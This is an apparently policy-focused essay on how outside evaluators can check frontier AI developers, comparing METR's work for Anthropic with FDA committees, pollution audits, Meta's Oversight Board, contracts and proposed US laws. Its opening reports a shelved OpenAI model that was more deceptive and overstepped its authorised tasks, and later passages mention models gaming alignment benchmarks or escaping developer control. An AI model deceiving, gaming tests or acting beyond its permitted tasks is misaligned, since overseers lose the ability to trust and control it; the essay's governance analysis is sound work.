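In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had intended to release in October, because of its own test results. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

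This is better evidence of restraint than a promise would be, because OpenAI gave up revenue, at least for a while. A decision against a developer's own interest is more informative than one in its favour. This decision also counts against the view that developers always give in to commercial pressure.

OpenAI's decision is limited evidence of how a developer would respond to an outside evaluator's objection. OpenAI shelved one version of a product and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that deceives its users and ignores its limits is a poor product. A ruling that a well-behaved model was too capable would be a harder test, because customers might want the capability that crossed the threshold. Most importantly, OpenAI's leaders acted on the findings of their own staff. Nobody has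 yet seen what a leading developer does when an outside evaluator formally rules that a model has crossed a pause threshold and the developer's own experts disagree.

### Evaluators compared with an FDA committee

An objection is worth more if the person making it doesn't depend on the company concerned. The comparison below uses METR and Anthropic because their arrangements are unusually well documented.

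| | FDA advisory committee | METR's work on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | The FDA, which screens them for conflicts of interest | Anthropic, with the trust's approval for formal reviews of Risk Reports |
| Who pays them? | The government, partly out of fees from sponsors | Not Anthropic, in the one recent evaluation whose terms METR describes as unpaid |
| What can they see? | The sponsor's evidence and the FDA staff's analysis | What Anthropic agrees to share, which has increased sharply |
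| What becomes public? | The meeting and its transcript, apart from any closed session | METR's conclusions, with some of the evidence redacted |

On paper, Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest are in some ways stricter than the FDA's. An organisation that reviews a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The same applies to the people doing the review and their superiors, who also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. The policy doesn't mention waivers, whereas the FDA granted 24 to members of its cancer-drug committee over about seven years.

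Even so, the critic SE Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

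METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and its choice of numbers, which is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The ties could still have a subtler effect, such as making evaluators more likely to give people they know the benefit of the doubt on a close question. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer.

Working without a fee removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator still needs access to models and internal data, which a developer can decline to renew. Anthropic recognises this problem in its policy, where its example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team that would have no income or standing if Anthropic and other AI developers stopped using it. METR is somewhat protected because it works with several developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which METR used the most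 capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any one company could still cut off METR's access to its own models and data, though this would not end all of METR's work.

#### Access

Access has improved quickly. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 for the evaluation it published in September 2026. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report. They drew only on the internal version of that report and called their review relatively lightweight.

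Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. For the November study of its rate of progress, Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

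An FDA committee rarely gets this close to a sponsor's daily work. But a sponsor that wants approval has to give the FDA extensive evidence, and the agency can refuse the application if the evidence is inadequate. An AI developer, by contrast, can withhold information from an evaluator and keep training its model.

Evaluators also have less to measure a model against than a drug committee, which usually has clinical trials designed around a stated outcome. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies seldom make structured safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. With evidence like this, an honest evaluator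 will often conclude that it is "plausible" the model has crossed a threshold, and a developer can easily set that finding aside.

#### Publication

Anthropic's power over what METR publishes has also changed. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Under the arrangement announced that month, Anthropic can't veto the embedded team's conclusions.

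An AI developer can still redact the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable motive, and it also serves safety if faster progress is itself dangerous. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material.

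Readers of the study can see METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it. If Anthropic had rejected the conclusion, it could have said that the full evidence pointed the other way, and outsiders would have had to choose which organisation to trust. The FDA also protects trade secrets, but its committee debates most of the evidence in public, so a specialist who wasn't on the panel can judge whether an override was reasonable.

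### When the audited firm no longer chooses the auditor

There is little direct evidence on how AI evaluators behave when a developer chooses them, but a large experiment on pollution audits tested a similar arrangement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these rules for some plants, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

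The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians revisited some of the plants to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate emissions, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were writing down whatever number would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them, so the difference came more from the arrangement than from individual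 auditors' honesty.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and the checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. This matters for AI because the existing arrangements include only some of these reforms. METR has worked for Anthropic without pay, and the trust approves the evaluators of Risk Reports. But Anthropic still proposes those evaluators, nobody assigns evaluators at random, and no second team routinely repeats their work.

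AI evaluators may also be less compromised than Gujarat's auditors were. Those auditors competed for repeat business from the plants, and their readings went to a regulator without much public scrutiny. METR publishes under its own name and would lose much of its influence if people stopped believing it. The experiment is a better guide to what could happen if evaluation became a routine paid service, with many firms competing for a few wealthy clients.

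Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult while so few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. A central fund would be easier to set up, with every developer contributing and someone else choosing the evaluator. Repeat checks would work well for a test with a definite result, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system, but less well for a forecast of how fast AI research will accelerate, where two careful teams could honestly disagree.

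Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator because it could fine plants or order them to close. An AI evaluator with the same independence would probably report more candidly, but a developer that can reject its findings faces no comparable penalty.

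## Advisory rulings that the developer may reject

An advisory ruling isn't binding, so it can only have an effect by influencing the people who read it. The developer's executives may learn something from it, and it may make an override embarrassing or give other people grounds to oppose one.

### How advice constrains a decision-maker

New information can change the mind of an executive with a financial stake, even if it is never published, but it won't always change the decision. In the earlier illustration, the developer would pause if a ruling put the risk at 9% but not if it put the risk at 1%, even though the public would still be better off with a pause. Information therefore changes such decisions mainly when the danger is severe or the remedy is easy to adopt. Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 had a fairly easy remedy, because Anthropic could work on the fault and still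 release the model.

Rejecting an advisory ruling embarrasses a developer only if the rejection is published. A company may fear embarrassment more than a government agency does, because it could lose customers and investors. But a developer can usually give a technical reason for an override, and most readers can't judge whether the reason is good. Embarrassment also fades if developers reject rulings every few months, because each new rejection gets less attention.

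A ruling can also help people who have some power of their own. The judge in the Plan B case, for example, used the committees' vote as evidence against the FDA. Similarly, a developer's directors could use a ruling to question the chief executive, and a regulator could use it to open an inquiry.

| Who might act on the ruling | Does this still work if the developer profits from continuing? | Must the ruling be public? |
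|---|---|---|
| Executives who learn something new | Mainly if the danger is severe or the remedy is cheap | No |
| Executives who fear embarrassment | Yes, if outsiders can judge the override | Yes |
| The board | Partly, since directors answer to the same shareholders | No, but someone has to send it to them |
| Staff | Partly, since many own shares | No, if it circulates inside the company |
| Customers | Yes, if the danger would affect them | Yes |
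| Regulators | Yes, if the law gives them a power to use | No, a confidential copy is enough |

If only the executives see the ruling, everything depends on the first row.

### Data monitoring committees

During clinical trials, drug companies already receive advice that they may reject. A data monitoring committee of experts reviews a trial's results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. The company sponsoring the trial sets up the committee and makes the final decision, according to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). An AI developer that overrides an external evaluator is more like this company than like the FDA, because the company may reject advice about a product it wants to sell.

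The 2024 document is a draft that would replace guidance from 2006. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* notes that it is not in effect. The committees predate both documents. In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed a formal committee to review trial data, because people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its early results.

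Most of these trials compare patients who receive a new treatment with patients who don't. While a trial is running, normally only the committee and its statisticians see each group's results, because a sponsor that knew which group was doing better might run the trial differently. If the committee recommends a change, it gives the sponsor only the data the sponsor needs to decide. A sponsor therefore can't easily claim to know the interim results better than its committee does. An AI developer can nearly always claim to know its own test results better than an external evaluator does, because it sees them first and chooses which ones to share.

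Under the draft, committee members should have no significant financial connection to the sponsor apart from their pay for serving, and no other role in designing or running the trial. The FDA warns against defining independence too rigidly, since that could exclude the researchers who know the subject best. A written plan sets the criteria for stopping early because a drug works, and both the committee and the trial's leaders must accept it. Safety decisions leave more room for judgment. The committee weighs the harms against the possible benefits and can recommend milder steps than stopping, such as a lower dose or a temporary halt until it resolves a particular doubt.

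The sponsor's freedom to reject this advice has limits. If a committee's safety recommendation points to serious, unexpected side effects, the sponsor must investigate, and it must report them to the FDA if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them. The FDA also recommends that sponsors tell it about every safety recommendation, however minor the side effects. If a sponsor ignores its committee's safety advice, the FDA may well find out, and it can order the trial to stop. AI developers have no equivalent regulator in the United States.

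Sponsors usually choose whether to have a committee, which is the weaker part of the arrangement. FDA regulations require one only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent. The agency "strongly recommends" one when participants are at risk of death or serious illness.

### A sponsor that went against its committee

In February 2017, the committee for the ADAPT trial recommended that Argos Therapeutics stop it. The trial was testing rocapuldencel-T, an immunotherapy made individually for each patient, in 462 people with advanced kidney cancer. According to Argos Therapeutics' *Argos Reports Interim Results of the ADAPT Trial*, the committee thought the trial was unlikely to show a significant improvement in survival. It noted that patients had generally tolerated the treatment well.

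In the interim results, patients who received rocapuldencel-T alongside a standard drug survived for an estimated median of 27.7 months, compared with 32.4 months for those on the standard drug alone, according to BioCentury's *FDA agrees with Argos' decision to continue Phase III of rocapuldencel-T*. The estimated death rate was 10% higher with the new treatment, but this was uncertain, with a range from 17% lower to 46% higher.

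Argos decided to continue after discussing the results with the trial's two principal investigators. The Hospitalist reported that they and the company thought the data were too immature to show the delayed effects of an immunotherapy. One of the investigators, Robert Figlin, told BioWorld that he wanted longer-term data before deciding whether the treatment worked. Argos said that the FDA agreed with its decision. The company later discontinued the trial.

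Argos's override was defensible at the time because the results had not ruled out a benefit, there was a scientific reason to wait, and the treatment seemed fairly safe. But rocapuldencel-T was the company's lead product, and a company in that position might have given the same explanation even if its case had been much weaker. The FDA's agreement was better evidence for judging the decision than anything Argos said about its own drug, although it was Argos that reported the agreement.

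Publicity did not stop Argos from continuing either. Its shares fell by more than 66% when the committee's finding became public, according to BioPharma Dive, but investors were probably reacting to the news that the drug might not work rather than to the decision to continue. A ruling that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold might even raise a developer's share price, because investors would also learn from it how capable the model is.

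The Argos case differs from an AI threshold mainly in who bears the consequences of a mistake. A sponsor that continues a futile trial of a well-tolerated drug wastes mostly its own money, though patients also give up time and perhaps the chance to try something else. A developer that wrongly continues past a pause threshold endangers other people. The Argos case is therefore a reasonable argument for letting a company reject advice that its product won't work, but a poor one for letting it reject advice that its product is unsafe.

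### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known arrangement of this kind at a technology company is the Oversight Board of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta announced the Board in 2018, after public anger over how the company policed users' posts. The Board's members come from outside Meta and hear appeals about individual posts. Meta has promised to obey their rulings on whether a post stays up. The Board also recommends policy changes, which Meta may reject but must respond to publicly.

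Meta can't easily punish the Board for an unwelcome decision. Members serve fixed terms, and the Board's money sits in an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take back what it has already committed, according to the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. Meta still decides whether to add more. In May 2026, despite more than a year of public criticism from the Board, Meta committed enough to keep it running through 2028, as Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reported.

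Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations, according to the Board's review. Other counts differ in what they include. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives 74% of 317, but that includes recommendations still in progress and ones that Meta says describe work it already does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80% of 326, which includes recommendations whose feasibility Meta has only agreed to explore.

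Some of the Board's advice has led to real changes at Meta. On the Board's advice, Meta stopped automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", near the name of a person or group it considered dangerous. The Board's data team then found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word had risen by 19.5%. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, credits the Board's guidance with clearer notices to users whose posts Meta removes after a government complaint. Meta probably gave up little by making these changes, so a high rate of adoption is weaker evidence of how a company would treat advice to give up something valuable.

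Meta also decides whether it has carried out a recommendation. The Board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, quick access to its replacement. The Board would consider this done when Meta supplied a full list of those researchers and showed that at least 75% had gained access within three weeks. In its status report for late 2025, Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation "complete". An AI developer could similarly accept a ruling, carry out part of what the evaluator recommended and declare the recommendation complete.

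### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta removed restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and said it would stop proactively scanning for less severe violations.

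Meta did not consult the Oversight Board beforehand, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. The Board first responded mildly, saying it looked forward to working with Meta to understand the changes. Within days, its co-chair Michael McConnell said in a radio interview that Meta seemed to be giving in to political pressure, as Fortune (2025) reported.

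The Oversight Board responded formally in April, in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. It found that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing about whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations, some about the new policies. One was to keep comparing Community Notes with fact-checking for speed and accuracy. At the end of 2025, Meta still listed this as "assessing feasibility" in its status report.

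In November 2025 the Board accepted Meta's request for advice on how to decide whether to leave out any countries when expanding Community Notes abroad. The Oversight Board's *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*, published in March 2026, warned about repressive governments and certain kinds of election. The Board also asked Meta to report every six months on its criteria. In its *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promised to implement this request "in part".

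By September, Meta had announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta with testing before a wider launch. But it said that some of those countries had the risk factors it had described, and that it had not yet received the first report on Meta's criteria. It also objected to any plan to replace fact-checkers with the notes, which Meta was considering, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). In October, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta had still not set the public measures of how well it protects elections that the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 vote.

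Meta did all of this without defying a binding decision. The Board can bind Meta only on individual posts, which matter little to its business, and can only give advice on the policies that matter most. An AI developer could likewise obey evaluators on small matters, such as the wording of a safety report, and keep the decision to pause for itself. The Board's strong protections kept it independent and outspoken but did not give it a say before the most important decision.

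### The case for keeping rulings advisory

The best argument for making rulings advisory is that nobody yet knows how to make them reliable. A clinical trial's data monitoring committee compares two groups of patients and can apply stopping criteria that everyone accepted in advance. AI evaluators seldom have such criteria, so their findings are often tentative. If a tentative finding forced a developer to stop, one badly designed test could waste an enormous amount of money. A mistaken ruling does much less damage if it is advisory, and other researchers can check the evaluator's past findings against what later happened. A few years of these checks would show which evaluators deserve more power.

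This argument is about false alarms, though. When the evaluator is right, a developer that ignores its ruling can cause serious harm to everyone else. The argument also gets weaker as testing improves, so it supports making rulings advisory for a limited period better than it supports making them advisory permanently.

Evaluators may also be more candid when their rulings aren't binding. An evaluator that knows a positive ruling will halt a training run might hesitate to make one on borderline evidence, particularly if it has friends at the company or hopes to work with it again. Developers might also be more open, because a company has less reason to hide awkward results from an evaluator that can only advise it, and evaluators currently depend on companies to give them access voluntarily.

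There is little evidence on how large this effect is. The Gujarat experiment didn't test it, because plants in both groups faced the same possible penalties. But the auditors there still became more honest, so candour may depend more on the evaluator's independence than on low stakes. The argument about access is stronger, at least until a law requires developers to give evaluators access.

### What would make an advisory ruling stronger

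The evaluator should deliver its ruling before the developer decides. Anthropic's outside reviewers may see its Risk Report only after the executives have decided, when changing course means admitting a mistake. The FDA's draft guidance addresses a similar problem in short trials, which may finish before a committee can meet. It suggests building in pauses, for example before researchers raise the dose. A developer could likewise pause at fixed points in a training run and wait for the evaluator's ruling.

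The evaluator should also be free to publish its conclusion in its own words. Monitoring committees keep interim results confidential because a leak could spoil the trial, but a conclusion about an AI model seldom needs that protection. The developer could still redact details that would help someone misuse the model or copy its methods. If it rejected the ruling, it would have to publish its reasons and say what evidence would change its mind. Meta gets 60 days to answer its Oversight Board, which would be far too long if training continued while the evaluator waited. It would be more useful to give the developer a week and pause training until it published its reply. The evaluator, not the developer, would then say whether the developer had met the recommendations.

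Protecting an evaluator from dismissal would take more than secure funding. A developer could put several years of fees into a trust, as Meta did, and appoint evaluators for fixed terms, but even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access to its models. The contract would have to guarantee access to every new frontier model during the evaluator's term, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator's successor.

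Each ruling should go to the chief executive, the board and any regulator with authority over the developer at the same time. Otherwise the chief executive, who is most likely to reject the ruling, also controls who else hears about it.

Finally, evaluators need the right to raise questions that the developer hasn't asked, including the right to comment publicly on any proposed change to a threshold before it takes effect. Meta's Oversight Board had no such right in January 2025, and it formally objected three months after the announcement.

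## Binding rulings that the developer must obey

A developer could adopt all of these improvements and still reject the ruling. If the ruling is binding, the developer gives up that choice before anyone knows whether the ruling will be welcome.

### Why a promise to pause is hard to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a flood plain as one example. A government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. But people know that once enough houses exist, the government will prefer building a dam to letting them flood. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dam. The government meant well throughout, but the plan that was best in advance was no longer best once the houses were there. Economists call this time inconsistency.

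A promise to pause has the same weakness. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit by promising to obey an evaluator, because customers, recruits and lawmakers trust it more. There is a one in five chance of an adverse ruling, and by pausing the developer would then give up 3 units, its net gain from continuing in the earlier illustration. It expects to lose 0.6 on average and gain 1, so it is glad to make the promise. But by the time an adverse ruling arrives, the developer has already had the benefit and would lose 3 by pausing. It will want to continue unless the trust it would lose by breaking the promise is worth at least that much.

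Outsiders who foresee this won't trust the promise. A developer that can bind itself gains 0.4 on average, while one that can only promise gains nothing. Binding rulings can therefore benefit the developer as well as the public, as long as the developer can't easily undo them after a ruling goes against it.

### A contract with the evaluator

The quickest way to make a ruling binding is a contract in which the developer agrees to stop training if the evaluator finds that the model has crossed a threshold. If the developer kept training, the evaluator could sue.

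If a developer broke a contract to obey an evaluator's rulings, the evaluator would have trouble getting a useful remedy. Courts normally award damages for the loss a breach causes the other party, and an evaluator loses almost nothing when a developer keeps training. The contract could name a large sum instead, but US courts generally won't enforce a sum far out of proportion to any likely loss. The evaluator would need a court order stopping the training run. Judges can grant one when money isn't an adequate remedy, but they don't have to, and the developer might finish training before the court ruled.

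The developer and the evaluator can also change the contract whenever they both agree. An evaluator that wanted access to next year's models might quietly waive a ruling, and the people the model endangered would normally have no right to object. The contract could give a third party, such as a charity, the right to enforce it and to veto amendments. This would make a quiet waiver much harder and would require no new legislation.

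### The company's charter and its safety committee

A developer could instead write the restriction into its own constitution. Delaware law may limit a board's ability to let an outsider make such an important decision, because it makes directors responsible for managing the company. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can't give away their core management duties, but that an agreement isn't improper merely because it limits what a board can do later. Two years later, in *Quickturn v. Shapiro*, the same court struck down a takeover defence that would have stopped a newly elected board from using an important power for six months. A court would probably uphold a narrow agreement to pause one model until its safeguards improve, but it might not uphold an open-ended veto over everything the company trains.

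The restriction would be safer in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Delaware's corporation statute allows a certificate to give some of the board's powers to other people, and to make a provision depend on a finding by an outside person or body. A certificate could therefore bar the company from continuing a training run after a named evaluator has ruled against it. The board and the stockholders would both have to approve any change to the certificate. This takes time in a company with many stockholders, but a few founders who control most of the votes could do it in a day, so the certificate should also require an outsider's consent to any change.

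Enforcement is the weaker part of this route. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, only stockholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Stockholders who expect to profit from continued training have little reason to sue.

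OpenAI has a public enforcer as well. When it restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because a charity controlled it and state attorneys general supervise charities. In return, OpenAI made commitments to both about its governance. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own release thresholds. On safety and security questions, directors of the for-profit company must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the for-profit company's board meetings but may not join the board.

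These undertakings are the closest thing any leading developer has to a binding stop, and an attorney general could ask a court to enforce them. But they allow the committee to halt a release without requiring it to do so when a model crosses a threshold. The committee is also part of OpenAI's own structure, and the charity held about 26% of the for-profit company after the restructuring, so the charity gains if the company's value rises. The committee could bind itself further by resolving to halt any model that an outside evaluator ruled against, but it could later withdraw that resolution.

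### Published frameworks that the law enforces

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of a developer's promises legally binding. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use and how they involve outside assessors. If a developer committed in its framework to obey an evaluator's ruling, overriding that ruling would break the law.

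Only California's attorney general can bring a case for such a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million each time. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much about every 26 minutes. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary on privacy and AI law, reports that comparable state laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million, while a federal draft from June 2026 allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. Even a year of daily fines for one violation under the federal draft would cost this developer less than 2% of its revenue. Fines of this size matter mostly because they publicly establish that the company broke the law.

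The developer also writes the framework and can change it. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. A developer that dislikes a ruling could therefore remove its duty to obey and publish the justification up to 30 days later. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment while SB 53 was in force. A requirement that changes take effect only after several months, and never apply to a model already in training, would close most of this gap.

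A duty to keep promises may also discourage companies from making them. A company can hardly violate a framework in which it promises only to "consider outside advice." Several other states have followed California's approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus that developers should have to implement and publish safety frameworks. These laws increase the consequences of breaking a clear promise, but someone else has to require the promise.

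### A public licence

Under a licensing law, the developer needs the government's permission to proceed, whether or not it has promised to seek it. A developer that went ahead without permission could face court orders and, if the law provided for them, criminal charges. It could escape the requirement only by persuading lawmakers or regulators to change it.

The details of a licence requirement can still make it ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, examines mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would then let models through by being slow. A late FDA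 review, by contrast, keeps a new drug off the market.

### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. None is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

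Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would evaluate the models.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test each model before its release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This comes closest to a pause threshold, because it could slow development as well as stop a release. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, though the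 Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. She introduced the original version in July with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised bill. Under the July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have hired a licensed verification organisation to assess their safeguards continuously. If the organisation determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could have suspended the model's development, release or internal use.

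| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the model? | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Private verification organisations |
| Who can stop it? | The government | The Commerce Secretary | The government (the Commerce Secretary in the July version) |
| When? | Before release, by withholding approval | Before release or internal use, or in an emergency | When the model is dangerous (an imminent catastrophic risk in the July version) |
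| Could the developer appeal? | Probably in court, under general administrative law | The sponsors promise due process | The July version provided a hearing, then court review |

Under the July version, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to a federal court in Washington. A developer that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. The threat of prosecution probably matters more than the fine, which for the developer in the earlier example would be about 18% of revenue.

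The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and "strong government oversight and due process," according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Even if a bill had no appeal clause, a developer could normally challenge a refusal or a stop order under the Administrative Procedure Act, as a drug company can.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a private evaluator's finding would not by itself bind the developer. The evaluator would report a danger, and the Secretary would decide whether to act on the report. As in the FDA's arrangement, the Secretary could override the evaluator, but the developer, like the sponsor, could not.

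The July version also let the Secretary suspend a model only if its catastrophic risk was present or impending. This was stricter than the test verification organisations would apply, which was whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, much like the test for the public as a whole in the earlier illustration. A model that might enable a disaster in two years could fail the verification organisations' test without posing a risk immediate enough for suspension. Developers set pause thresholds to catch dangerous capabilities early, so many rulings that a model had crossed a threshold would probably not have justified a stop order.

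Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill with a similar limit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. A high threshold protects against hasty orders, but Anthropic would be subject to those orders, which is a reason to give less weight to its view of where the threshold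 should be.

### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Hashim and colleagues describe the proposal as a call for standards that would keep people in control. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the limits would change over time and that a company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

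Someone would have to judge whether a model had reached a limit and whether the company's safeguards were good enough to go beyond it. For the first question, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores mean better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or piece of a word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. An outside evaluator could compute the score on text the model had never seen, with little room for argument about the result.

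The argument would be about what the score meant. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text. A company could then stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous.

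There is no comparable number for the adequacy of safeguards, so someone has to judge it. If each company judged its own safeguards, the limits would work much like today's voluntary frameworks. If companies judged each other's, each would gain from holding back a rival. The judge would therefore have to be an outside body with the power to refuse approval. Companies could grant that power by contract, but they could also let the contract lapse. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also raise antitrust problems, which is another reason to involve the government.

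### What if the evaluator is wrong?

A binding ruling stops the developer even when the evaluator is wrong. How much this matters depends on how accurate the evaluator is and how many models are dangerous.

In the earlier illustration, continuing has a benefit of 5 and a possible harm of 1,000. If a safe model has a 0.1% chance of causing the harm and a dangerous model has a 1.9% chance, continuing is worth 4 to the public with a safe model and −14 with a dangerous one. Pausing is worth 0. The evaluator is equally likely to be wrong about either kind of model. Both risks are below the developer's own limit, so it continues with either model if it can.

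| Average result for the public | Half of models are dangerous | One model in ten is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Developer ignores every ruling | −5 | +2.2 |
| Binding ruling, evaluator right 90% of the time | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Binding ruling, evaluator right 60% of the time | −1.6 | +1.6 |

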